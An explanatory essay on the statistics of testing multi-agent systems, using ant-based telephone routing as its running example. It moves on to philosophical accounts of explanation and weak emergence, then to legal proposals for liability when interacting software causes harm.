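
Statistical model checking simulates a system many times instead of searching through every state. Legay and Delahaye (2010) describe the basic procedure in *Statistical Model Checking*. The operator first states a property that a finished run either has or lacks, such as "fewer than 3 per cent of calls fail in the second half of the run". A computer then simulates independent runs, each with fresh random numbers, and scores each run 1 if it has the property and 0 otherwise. Finally, it calculates what the total score implies about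 the true probability that a run has the property.

The number of runs needed depends on how precise and how certain the answer must be, not on how many states the system has. A network of 5,000 hosts needs no more runs than a network of 5, although each run takes longer. The method works on any system that someone can run, including one whose code nobody can read, and many computers can share the runs.

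The simplest calculation applies when no run fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs all succeed, they support the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of runs fail, because a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would produce 300 successes in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. A claim that fewer than one run in a million fails requires about 3 million runs without a failure, which would take a single computer about 35 days at one second per run. If one run fails, the operator needs about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim.

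Small samples establish very little. In Kasnesis and colleagues' 2026 demonstration, a language model repaired a failing agent once. At the same confidence level, a single success is compatible with a repair method that fails 95 per cent of the time.

When some runs fail, the operator usually wants to estimate the rate. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs that is enough whatever the true rate turns out to be. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) states it as

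n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²), rounded up

where δ is the largest acceptable error and 1 − α is the confidence. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, n is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. An error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.84 million.

The formula gives a conservative estimate of the number of runs needed. The usual approximation, based on the bell curve, requires at most 9,604 for the same precision. With 100 runs, the margin is about 14 percentage points under Hoeffding's inequality and at most 10 under the approximation. Riedl's 2025 guessing games used about 100 groups for each prompt with four of the models, so under the approximation, a measured success rate of 61 per cent means the true rate is probably between 51 and 71 per cent.

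Often the operator only needs to know whether a system is good enough, and can then stop testing early. Legay and Delahaye describe a test by the statistician Abraham Wald that checks after every run whether there is enough evidence to decide. Suppose the operator wants to accept a system in which at least 97 per cent of runs succeed and reject one in which at most 93 per cent do, with about a 5 per cent risk of either mistake. The operator can accept the system after 70 successes in a row. Each failure adds about 20 to the number of successes required, and if the first four runs all fail, the operator can reject the system. A test with a fixed number of runs would need roughly 300. If the true rate lies between 93 and 97 per cent, the test can lead to either decision, so the operator has to choose limits between which either would be acceptable.

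Simulation also requires a probability for everything that can vary. If two agents reach a host at the same moment and nothing determines which goes first, the programmer has to choose a rule, such as a coin toss. The resulting guarantee assumes that rule and might fail on a real host that always favours the agent from the north. Legay and Delahaye warned in 2010 that the method didn't work for systems that mix chance with such open choices. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) reports a sampling method for these systems that met its accuracy targets in every estimation experiment on a set of standard models, so the restriction has loosened.

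### What ten runs of the ants show

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested the ants on ten sequences of calls, with an unchanged call pattern and no random movement. The ants lost an average of 1.79 per cent of calls, with a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points between sequences. The standard error of the average is 0.54 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.17 percentage points. If the ten results are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average extends 2.26 standard errors either way, from about 1.4 to 2.2 per cent.

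This interval is for the long-run average over sequences generated in the same way. The result for a single new sequence can easily fall outside it, since the same assumptions give that result a range of about 0.5 to 3.1 per cent. An operator who promised customers a failure rate below 2.2 per cent every day would soon break that promise.

Ten runs would also be too few to support a guarantee about individual sequences. Even if all ten had stayed below a limit such as 3 per cent, the researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 26 per cent of sequences would exceed it. This bound would be valid only if they had chosen the limit before seeing the results.

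The interval should be calculated from the ten test runs, because calls within a run are not independent. They use the same pheromone tables and compete for the same hosts, so one full host can make dozens of them fail together. If calls failed independently, the failure rate would vary between runs by about 0.15 percentage points, but it varied by 0.54. For estimating the overall rate, the 7,500 calls in a run therefore gave only about as much information as 600 independent ones. Treating all of the roughly 75,000 calls as independent would shrink the interval to between 1.7 and 1.9 per cent, which is too narrow.

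Increasing the number of sequences to about 110 would have estimated the average to within 0.1 percentage points. Running that many was too slow on the computers of the 1990s but would be easy now.

### Conditions behind the number

Any such figure depends on the test runs resembling actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. They knew of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is for software. When the call pattern changed halfway through the ants' runs, an average of 2.72 per cent of calls failed, well outside the interval calculated for unchanged patterns. That interval was sound, but it did not apply to the changed traffic.

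A statistical reliability guarantee requires runs to be independent of each other, a condition that is easy to violate. A thousand interacting agents in one simulation count as one sample, as do 200 language-model agents that settle on a shared word. Separate runs can also share a hidden cause. If every run uses the same network layout, even a thousand runs provide no information about how results vary between layouts.

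A guarantee is also only as useful as the property it refers to. Suppose traffic is spread evenly over 30 towns, so that about one call in 15 starts or ends in any particular town. If a quarter of one town's calls failed and every other call got through, the overall failure rate would be about 1.7 per cent, which is slightly better than the ants' average and would meet a target of 2 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini similarly warn that in air traffic control, a few long interruptions may be less dangerous than many short ones with the same total length.

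Finally, the guarantee holds only if the system stays as it was during the tests. The weights of Wang and Suda's cyber-entities can mutate, so after some generations the operator may be running untested agents. An agent that moves to a new host meets different delays and neighbours. Small edits can matter too, as when one of Bin Tareaf's models stopped forming conventions after a table replaced a sentence in its prompt. Thousands of runs with the sentence would not have revealed that failure.

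Testing can still be useful when agents evolve, if the operator treats evolution as part of the system and lets it happen during every test run. The guarantee then covers the evolving population, but only for the length of a run. A thousand one-day simulations that all start from the same initial agents provide little evidence about the hundredth day of continuous operation.

Repairs raise the same problem. If the operator corrects a fault after a failed run, the earlier runs tested a different program. The correction may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad correction can do. In their view, the only way to become confident in a correction is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

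### When failures must be extremely rare

A telephone company can tolerate a few failed calls, and a few hundred simulated runs are enough to measure a failure rate of 2 per cent. An aircraft's control system, however, must usually have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure.

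Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test record shows about a program if the observer has no other reason to trust it. Under their assumptions, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour flight without failure and a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure. For a 50 per cent chance of a billion more hours without failure, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

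The record of the company that wrote a program can give some initial reason to trust it, but not nearly enough. If all ten of the company's earlier projects had succeeded, the same kind of reasoning would give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of success. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the common ones appear first. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the average reached after 130.

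Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy under test would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

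Engineers often try to avoid such tests by using several versions of a program, written by different teams, that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can verify the independence. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would probably miss it, and the engineers would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

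The same objection applies to the argument that mobile agents are robust because there are many of them. Agents that all follow the same rule are even less independent than programs written by separate teams.

The argument has limits, which its authors acknowledge. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program receiving only one input a day could meet the aircraft standard after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, doubts about the test equipment become more important, including whether the program that marks each run as a success or failure is correct. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and Littlewood and Strigini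 denied ever having set a fixed one, although others often credited them with doing so.

Bonabeau and colleagues worried that, with mobile agents, a rare combination of conditions could make the whole network fail, and this is the hard case for a statistical guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Neither a good record in ordinary traffic nor simulated sequences of calls, whether ten or ten thousand, could rule out such an event.

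### The case for experiment

In *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods*, Edmonds and Bryson argue that engineers can't rely on proof alone, even if testing can't exclude rare disasters. They argue that engineers who build complex groups of agents need to work more like experimental scientists.

Their first argument is mathematical. If a specification language includes basic arithmetic, no program can decide, for every specification and every piece of software, whether the two match. They show that this limit applies even to very simple agents. In their example, each agent has a few fixed plans and a store of tokens that grows by one at every step. Under each plan, the agent gives tokens to particular agents, then chooses its next plan by checking whether a store is empty. Groups of these agents can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so no single method can predict what every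 such group will do.

This result assumes that the agents' stores can grow without limit. Agents on real hosts have limited memory, so a complete check is possible in principle and is impractical only because there are too many states. The result also rules out only a single method that works for all programs. It may still be possible to prove properties of particular designs, such as Kouvaros and Lomuscio's swarms or Coppola and de Croon's pattern-forming robots.

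Their practical argument is stronger. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may describe the wrong situation. People also change what they do once a system is in place. For example, a program that detects one kind of fraud encourages criminals to try another. When many people's programs share a network, no designer has the complete description of it that a proof would need. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

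Edmonds and Bryson therefore treat a design as a hypothesis about how the system will behave. They recommend publishing reusable code with testable claims about it, the range of settings under which people have tested each claim, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. Other engineers could then add their own tests or try to refute the claims. This would make the conditions behind a reliability figure as easy to find as the figure.

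An entry for ant-based control might state that an average of 1.79 per cent of calls failed in ten sequences of 15,000 time steps. It would also specify that the tests used one layout of 30 hosts, each carrying up to 40 calls, with no broken links. An engineer with a 60-host network would see that nobody had tested the claim at that size, and could test it before deploying the ants.

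## Why is a reliability figure not an explanation?

When ants controlled the 30-host telephone network, an average of 1.79 per cent of calls failed. This reliability figure is not an explanation, because an explanation must cover why a result occurs and what would change it. One explanation of the low failure rate is that busy hosts delay the ants, which weakens the routes through those hosts and sends new calls elsewhere.

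Suppose an engineer wants to remove the delay to save the memory that hosts use for waiting ants. The engineer couldn't predict the effect from the figure of 1.79 per cent. According to the explanation, an ant's age would then depend only on the length of its trip, so the tables would favour short routes regardless of how full the hosts were. Calls would take much the same paths as under fixed shortest routes, where 12.57 per cent failed, so failures should rise a long way towards that level. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' main experiments did not include a run without the delay, so this prediction might be wrong, but an engineer could test it in an afternoon.

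### What makes something an explanation?

The philosopher Carl Hempel treated an explanation as an argument whose conclusion is the event to be explained. For example, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. The general law makes the conclusion certain. Many laws are only statistical, and *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) extends the idea to them. John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly when treated with penicillin. These premises make his recovery highly probable but not certain.

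On this view, a reliability figure can help explain why a particular call got through. The call was made on a network controlled by ants, where about 98 per cent of calls succeed.

Hempel saw that such arguments can conflict. In one of his examples, one urn gives a white ball 99 per cent of the time, while 999 others contain only black balls. Someone chooses an urn by lottery, happens to get the first one, and draws a white ball. The probability of that result was 99 per cent for a draw from that urn, but only about one in a thousand for the whole procedure. Both figures are correct, but they support opposite predictions about the ball's colour.

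The same thing can happen with telephone calls. A call on the ants' network has about a 98 per cent chance of success, but a call that starts at a full host is certain to fail. To solve this problem, Hempel required anyone using a statistical argument to take account of all the relevant evidence available. Under this rule, an engineer who has a reading from the full host cannot ignore it and use the network's average instead.

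Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objected that high probability does not explain anything by itself. Suppose Jones takes vitamin C and recovers from a cold within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so the argument has the same form as the one about penicillin, but almost all colds clear up that quickly without vitamin C too. Even certainty is not enough, because every man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

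Salmon proposed looking for factors that make a difference to the probability. Within a group A, a factor C is statistically relevant to a result B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A factor is relevant if the result is more or less common among members of the group that have it than in the group as a whole. To explain an event, one divides the group by every relevant factor, and no irrelevant ones, until no further division changes the probability. A man's age, job and health are relevant to his chance of living another ten years, but his eye colour and number plate are not.

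By this standard, the figure of 1.79 per cent explains nothing until it is compared with the figure for another routing method. If fixed routes had lost the same share of calls, the ants would have been as irrelevant as the vitamin C. But fixed routes lost far more calls on the same sequences, which shows that the routing method was relevant.

Statistical relevance can still mislead an operator who wants to improve a system. Suppose every host has a warning lamp that lights when the host is nearly full. Calls that reach a host with a lit lamp fail more often, so the lamp is statistically relevant, but removing it would not prevent any failures. Using Salmon's method, an engineer who divided the calls by how full the hosts were would discard the lamp, because it would then make no further difference to the failure rate. An engineer who had records only of lamps and failed calls could not make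 that division.

The philosopher James Woodward based his account of explanation on interventions, which are changes to one factor that leave the other possible causes alone. On this account, explaining a result means knowing how it would have differed if someone had changed the things it depends on. Adding capacity to the host prevents failed calls, while switching off the lamp has no effect, so the host's load, not the lamp, explains the failures. This is the most useful of these accounts for an operator, who has to decide what to change.

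### Results that only simulation can derive

Even if we know every rule in a system, we may have to run it to find out what it will do. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules governing the parts and from outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. The outside conditions include the starting state, anything that later enters the system, and chance events.

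In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off small moving patterns called gliders. The rules determined from the start whether it would grow forever, but nobody knew how to calculate the answer, so people ran it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, contrasts simulation with "short-cut" derivations, which give a system's future state without working through the intermediate steps. The model of agents sharing two hosts has a short cut. With a weight of 5 and no delay, each step multiplies a small imbalance by about −0.75, so after 20 steps it has shrunk to 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of its original size. Because this short cut exists, the way the two hosts settle is not weakly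 emergent in Bedau's sense, although no agent's program contains a plan for an even split.

Nobody has found a comparable formula for the share of calls that fail under Schoonderwoerd's ants. But Bedau's definition requires that no short cut exists, and failing to find one does not prove that. So it is an open question whether the ants' load balancing is weakly emergent in this strict sense.

Philosophers also dispute whether the definition describes the world or only the limits of human knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that the definition can only be about knowledge, because it depends on what people can derive. Bedau had argued that even a being that could calculate at unlimited speed would have to go through the simulation step by step. The dispute makes little difference to an operator, who has to run the simulation either way.

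Simulation easily produces reliability figures for weakly emergent results. For example, running the Game of Life from many random grids and counting how many soon produce a glider gives a simple statistical law for the probability that a random grid will do so. The law is useful and may be very accurate, but it doesn't identify which features of a grid lead to gliders.

A simulation also derives each result in full, but a full derivation doesn't necessarily explain the result. A complete record of one of Schoonderwoerd's runs would list the position and age of hundreds of ants at each of 15,000 steps. A reader could use it to check that the failed calls followed from the rules, but it would be too long to grasp as a whole. Bedau warns that such derivations are full of accidental detail and can hide simpler explanations that would also apply to systems with different rules and starting conditions.

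His second example shows how researchers can find a simpler explanation. In Norman Packard's model, agents search a grid for resources, and their genes determine how they react to what they sense. Agents that find enough resources reproduce, and mutations alter some of their offspring's genes. In a later version, each agent also had a gene for its mutation rate. These rates usually fell until most were between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

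The researchers suspected that the population was balancing two needs. A low mutation rate preserves strategies that work, while a high rate produces new ones to try. If so, a population that suddenly lost its good strategies would have nothing worth preserving, and its mutation rates should rise. To test this, they scrambled the behavioural genes of every living agent, in one run at step 333,333. The population immediately became much worse at gathering resources, and its average mutation rate rose sharply. Both returned to their earlier levels as the agents evolved good strategies again.

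Nobody could have calculated these mutation rates in advance, but the researchers correctly predicted which way the rates would move after an intervention. So a result can be impossible to derive without simulation and still have an explanation that a person can understand and use.

### What the stopped ants explain

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues wanted to know why their ants worked so well. The ants might have found a good set of tables early on and then kept it, or they might have been constantly adjusting the tables to current conditions. To test this, the researchers stopped launching ants halfway through some runs and let calls follow the tables as they stood. In some of these runs the pattern of calls stayed the same, and in others it changed as soon as the ants stopped.

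Frozen tables cannot adapt to a new pattern of calls. If they still do better than fixed shortest routes, the ants must have learned something useful whatever the pattern. The researchers concluded that the ants had learned the layout of the network. Some hosts lie on many of the shortest routes and tend to fill up first, whoever is calling whom, so tables that steer some calls around them help under almost any pattern.

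The table gives the average share of failed calls for ants without random movement and for the improved load agents, which the researchers stopped in the same way.

| What the routes could reflect | Ants | Improved load agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance only (fixed routes) | 12.53% | 12.53% |
| Layout (tables frozen, new call pattern) | 4.29% | 8.03% |
| Layout and call pattern (tables frozen, same pattern) | 2.11% | 6.43% |
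| Layout, call pattern and passing conditions (agents still running) | 1.79% | 4.22% |

Subtracting each row from the one above it gives a rough estimate of what each kind of adaptation contributed. For the ants, adapting to the layout cut failures by about 8.2 percentage points, adapting to the call pattern by another 2.2, and reacting to passing conditions by 0.3. In a test period of about 7,500 calls, these reductions saved roughly 620, 160 and 24 calls. More than three-quarters of the improvement would have remained even if the ants had been removed and the call pattern had changed completely.

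The load agents gained 4.5 points from the layout, 1.6 from the call pattern and 2.2 from continuing to run. Just over a quarter of their improvement therefore depended on constant adjustment, compared with 3 per cent for the ants. The ants' main advantage was that they had learned much better tables for the layout.

Part of the load agents' 2.2 points probably reflects the harm done by freezing the tables at a bad moment. Stopping an agent ends its adjustments but also preserves whatever it did last. If a load agent had just sent calls on a long detour around a host that was briefly full, the frozen tables kept that detour for the rest of the run. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also suspected that frozen tables sometimes recorded an unusual moment. The load agents' results varied nearly three times as much between sequences when the tables were frozen as when the agents kept running, whereas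 the ants' results varied only slightly more.

The contributions also depend on the order in which one adds them up. When the call pattern stayed the same, stopping the ants raised failures by 0.3 points. When the pattern changed, 2.72 per cent of calls failed with the ants running and 4.29 per cent with the tables frozen, so stopping the ants raised failures by almost 1.6 points, about five times as much. An operator could not tell from the running system's average failure rate that switching the ants off for a few hours would probably do little harm if people kept calling the same places, and considerably more if they did not.

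Calling the largest contribution "layout" is also a simplification, because every run had the same amount of traffic and generated call patterns in the same way. In very light traffic, hardly any calls would fail under any method, so the layout would seem not to matter. The 8.2 points are the benefit of adapting to this layout at this level of traffic.

These runs show what the ants had adapted to, but not which part of their rule was responsible. The delay at busy hosts, for example, both weakens the ants' marks and gives other routes a temporary advantage. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues pointed out that a host could produce the first effect alone by adding to an ant's recorded age and releasing it immediately. Comparing such ants with ordinary ones would show how much the waiting itself contributes. The researchers thought the two effects were particularly effective in combination, but gave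 no separate figures for each.

They also acknowledged that they did not know exactly how a network's layout and traffic determine the best settings. Their explanation is useful but partial, because it gives only the direction of some changes. With a longer delay, the system does more to avoid busy hosts and less to keep routes short. But the explanation does not show whether a longer delay would raise or lower the number of failed calls on a network of 60 hosts, where avoiding one busy host might mean passing through several others.

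### Relying on a system without understanding it

An operator can have good reason to rely on the ants without any of this knowledge. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a similar position about computer simulations in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism. A large simulation involves more steps than any person could follow, but they argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability can come from tests of the program, comparisons with other models, a record of earlier successes and failures, and the judgment of experts. Doctors relied on the same kind of evidence when they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

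Successful tests seem to be a better reason to trust a system than an explanation of how it works. A telephone company that has run ten thousand successful tests with its own network and traffic has better reason to switch on the ants than a company with an elegant explanation and no tests. Plausible explanations often fail. The ants' designers had good reasons to expect that random movement would help the tables recover from a change in the call pattern, but their ten sequences did not show a clear benefit.

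People can be justified in relying on a system without understanding it. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary office robots. One delivers mail by following a line painted on the floor. Its engineer understands how the robot moves and can work out where it will go, so if the company rearranges the office, the engineer repaints the line.

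The other robot clears up rubbish at night. Its designer produced it by artificial evolution, trying out many variations and keeping the ones that cleaned best. In tests, it picks up 72 per cent of the items on the floor, and the company's president happily buys it. The designer watches its strange path around the room but can only make educated guesses about why it works. If the company moves to another building, or decides that some of the paper on the floor should stay there, the designer's only option is to evolve the robot again.

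The 72 per cent reliability figure is a good reason to buy the robot for that office. The designer's lack of understanding becomes a problem only when the office or the task changes.

Ronald and Sipper concluded that such products need extremely rigorous testing. Engineers have a theory of how a conventional design works and know the conditions under which the theory holds, but nobody knows in advance the conditions under which an evolved design will keep working. In one of their examples, a program that balances the load on a group of web servers might work well in ordinary traffic, then suddenly get much worse when the servers are nearly saturated.

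Even a partial explanation can suggest where to look for such a failure. In light traffic, an ant that took a good route might arrive at age 4 and one that took a bad route at age 12. By Schoonderwoerd's formula, their marks have strengths of 0.025 and about 0.012, so the good route gets about twice as much reinforcement. In a network where nearly every host is full, long delays might mean the same two ants arrive at ages 100 and 300. Their marks then have almost equal strengths, about 0.0058 and 0.0053. The tables should therefore distinguish much less clearly between good and bad routes when the network is fullest. An engineer can work this out from the rule before anything goes wrong, then test the system under very heavy traffic to see how much it matters.

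Some uses of unexplained methods are harmless because people can check each result. Ronald and Sipper mention programs that use artificial evolution to work out how to pack goods. The search time is unpredictable, but anyone can see whether the boxes fit. An operator cannot check a routing table this way, because a table that looks sensible may still lead to failed calls an hour later.

### Compensation without a full explanation

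When a system causes harm, a court normally has to decide what caused it. Karnow argued in 1996 that this would become impossible for groups of programs like Alef, the imaginary air traffic control system, and proposed paying victims based on estimated risk.

American law distinguishes two kinds of cause. A cause in fact is roughly something without which the harm would not have happened. Almost every accident has many of these, including the victim getting up that morning, so courts also look for a proximate cause, which is one that counts as legally responsible for the harm. Whether a cause is proximate depends largely on whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm.

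Aircraft manufacturers, pilots, controllers and Alef itself are among those who write Alef's programs. Suppose several of the programs compete for memory, and Alef briefly loses contact with an aircraft at a critical moment. Every program may have done what its author intended, and no author could have foreseen the combination. Karnow concluded that a court would find many causes in fact but have no sensible way to pick out a proximate cause.

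Under the proposal, developers would submit their programs to a "Turing Registry", which would estimate the risk that each program posed and charge a premium, much as an insurer does. For a program that books travel, the Registry might ask how likely it is to deal with systems outside the travel business, which decisions it can make alone, and how quickly it deletes itself after moving to another network. Programs that could handle a wider range of situations would cost more to certify. Each certified program would carry an encrypted mark, and airlines and hotels would admit only programs with that mark.

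If Alef then guided an aircraft into a mountain, the Registry would pay without asking who was at fault or what anyone could have foreseen. This would avoid the hardest part of the legal inquiry, but the Registry would still have to establish that a certified program was a cause in fact of the crash.

Karnow acknowledged several difficulties. Programs that copy and change themselves would be hard to recognise later, so the mark would have to travel with the messages they send. People outside the network, such as residents who lose electricity because Alef has diverted it, might not be covered. Developers and companies would still go to court over what the Registry had agreed to cover. The proposal also leaves open whether examining the programs could reveal how dangerous they are in the long run.

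The last and most serious difficulty is that the Registry would assess programs one at a time, although by Karnow's own account the harm comes from how they combine. A car insurer can set a premium because it has records of many similar drivers, and one driver's risk depends only partly on the others. But in the two-host model, identical agents either settle down or swing back and forth forever, depending on how old their information is, so inspecting one agent would give no basis for choosing between a low premium and a high one. The Registry would need failure rates for whole systems in use, and those rates could change whenever a program joined or left.

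Paying the victims of one crash also does nothing to prevent the next one, which requires finding out what to change. The stopped ants suggest that Karnow was too pessimistic about whether anyone could do this. No single ant was responsible for the low failure rate, but the researchers could measure what the ants had contributed as a group by taking them away. Investigators with good records of an accident could replay it in a simulation, leaving out one program or one kind of interaction at a time. They might find that the crash would not have happened if programs had been unable to take memory from the radio link. Engineers would then know what to fix, even if no single program's author was to blame. The method depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces the pilots, the weather and everything else that mattered, and air traffic is much harder to reproduce than simulated telephone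 calls.

Lawyers have continued to look for someone to hold responsible. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, ask whether the programmer, the seller or the user should be responsible when a program learns from its surroundings and becomes unpredictable. They consider treating some programs as legal persons, as the law already treats companies and ships. For the short term, they favour interpreting and extending existing law.

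One way to extend existing law is to change who has to prove what. Karnow describes the 1948 California case *Summers v. Tice*, in which two people fired guns and only one hit the victim. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot that hit. Causation still mattered, but the burden of proof had moved to the defendants. Karnow notes that courts seldom allowed this.

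The European Union's revised product liability directive makes a similar shift much more widely available. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume the causal link. The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the injured person shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

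Unlike the Turing Registry, the directive creates no common fund, so the injured person still needs a defendant and a defective product. It also lets the defendant rebut the presumption, which gives manufacturers a reason to understand their systems and keep good records. A manufacturer that can replay an accident may be able to show that its program made no difference. A low failure rate would be much weaker evidence, because even a reliable program could have caused this accident.
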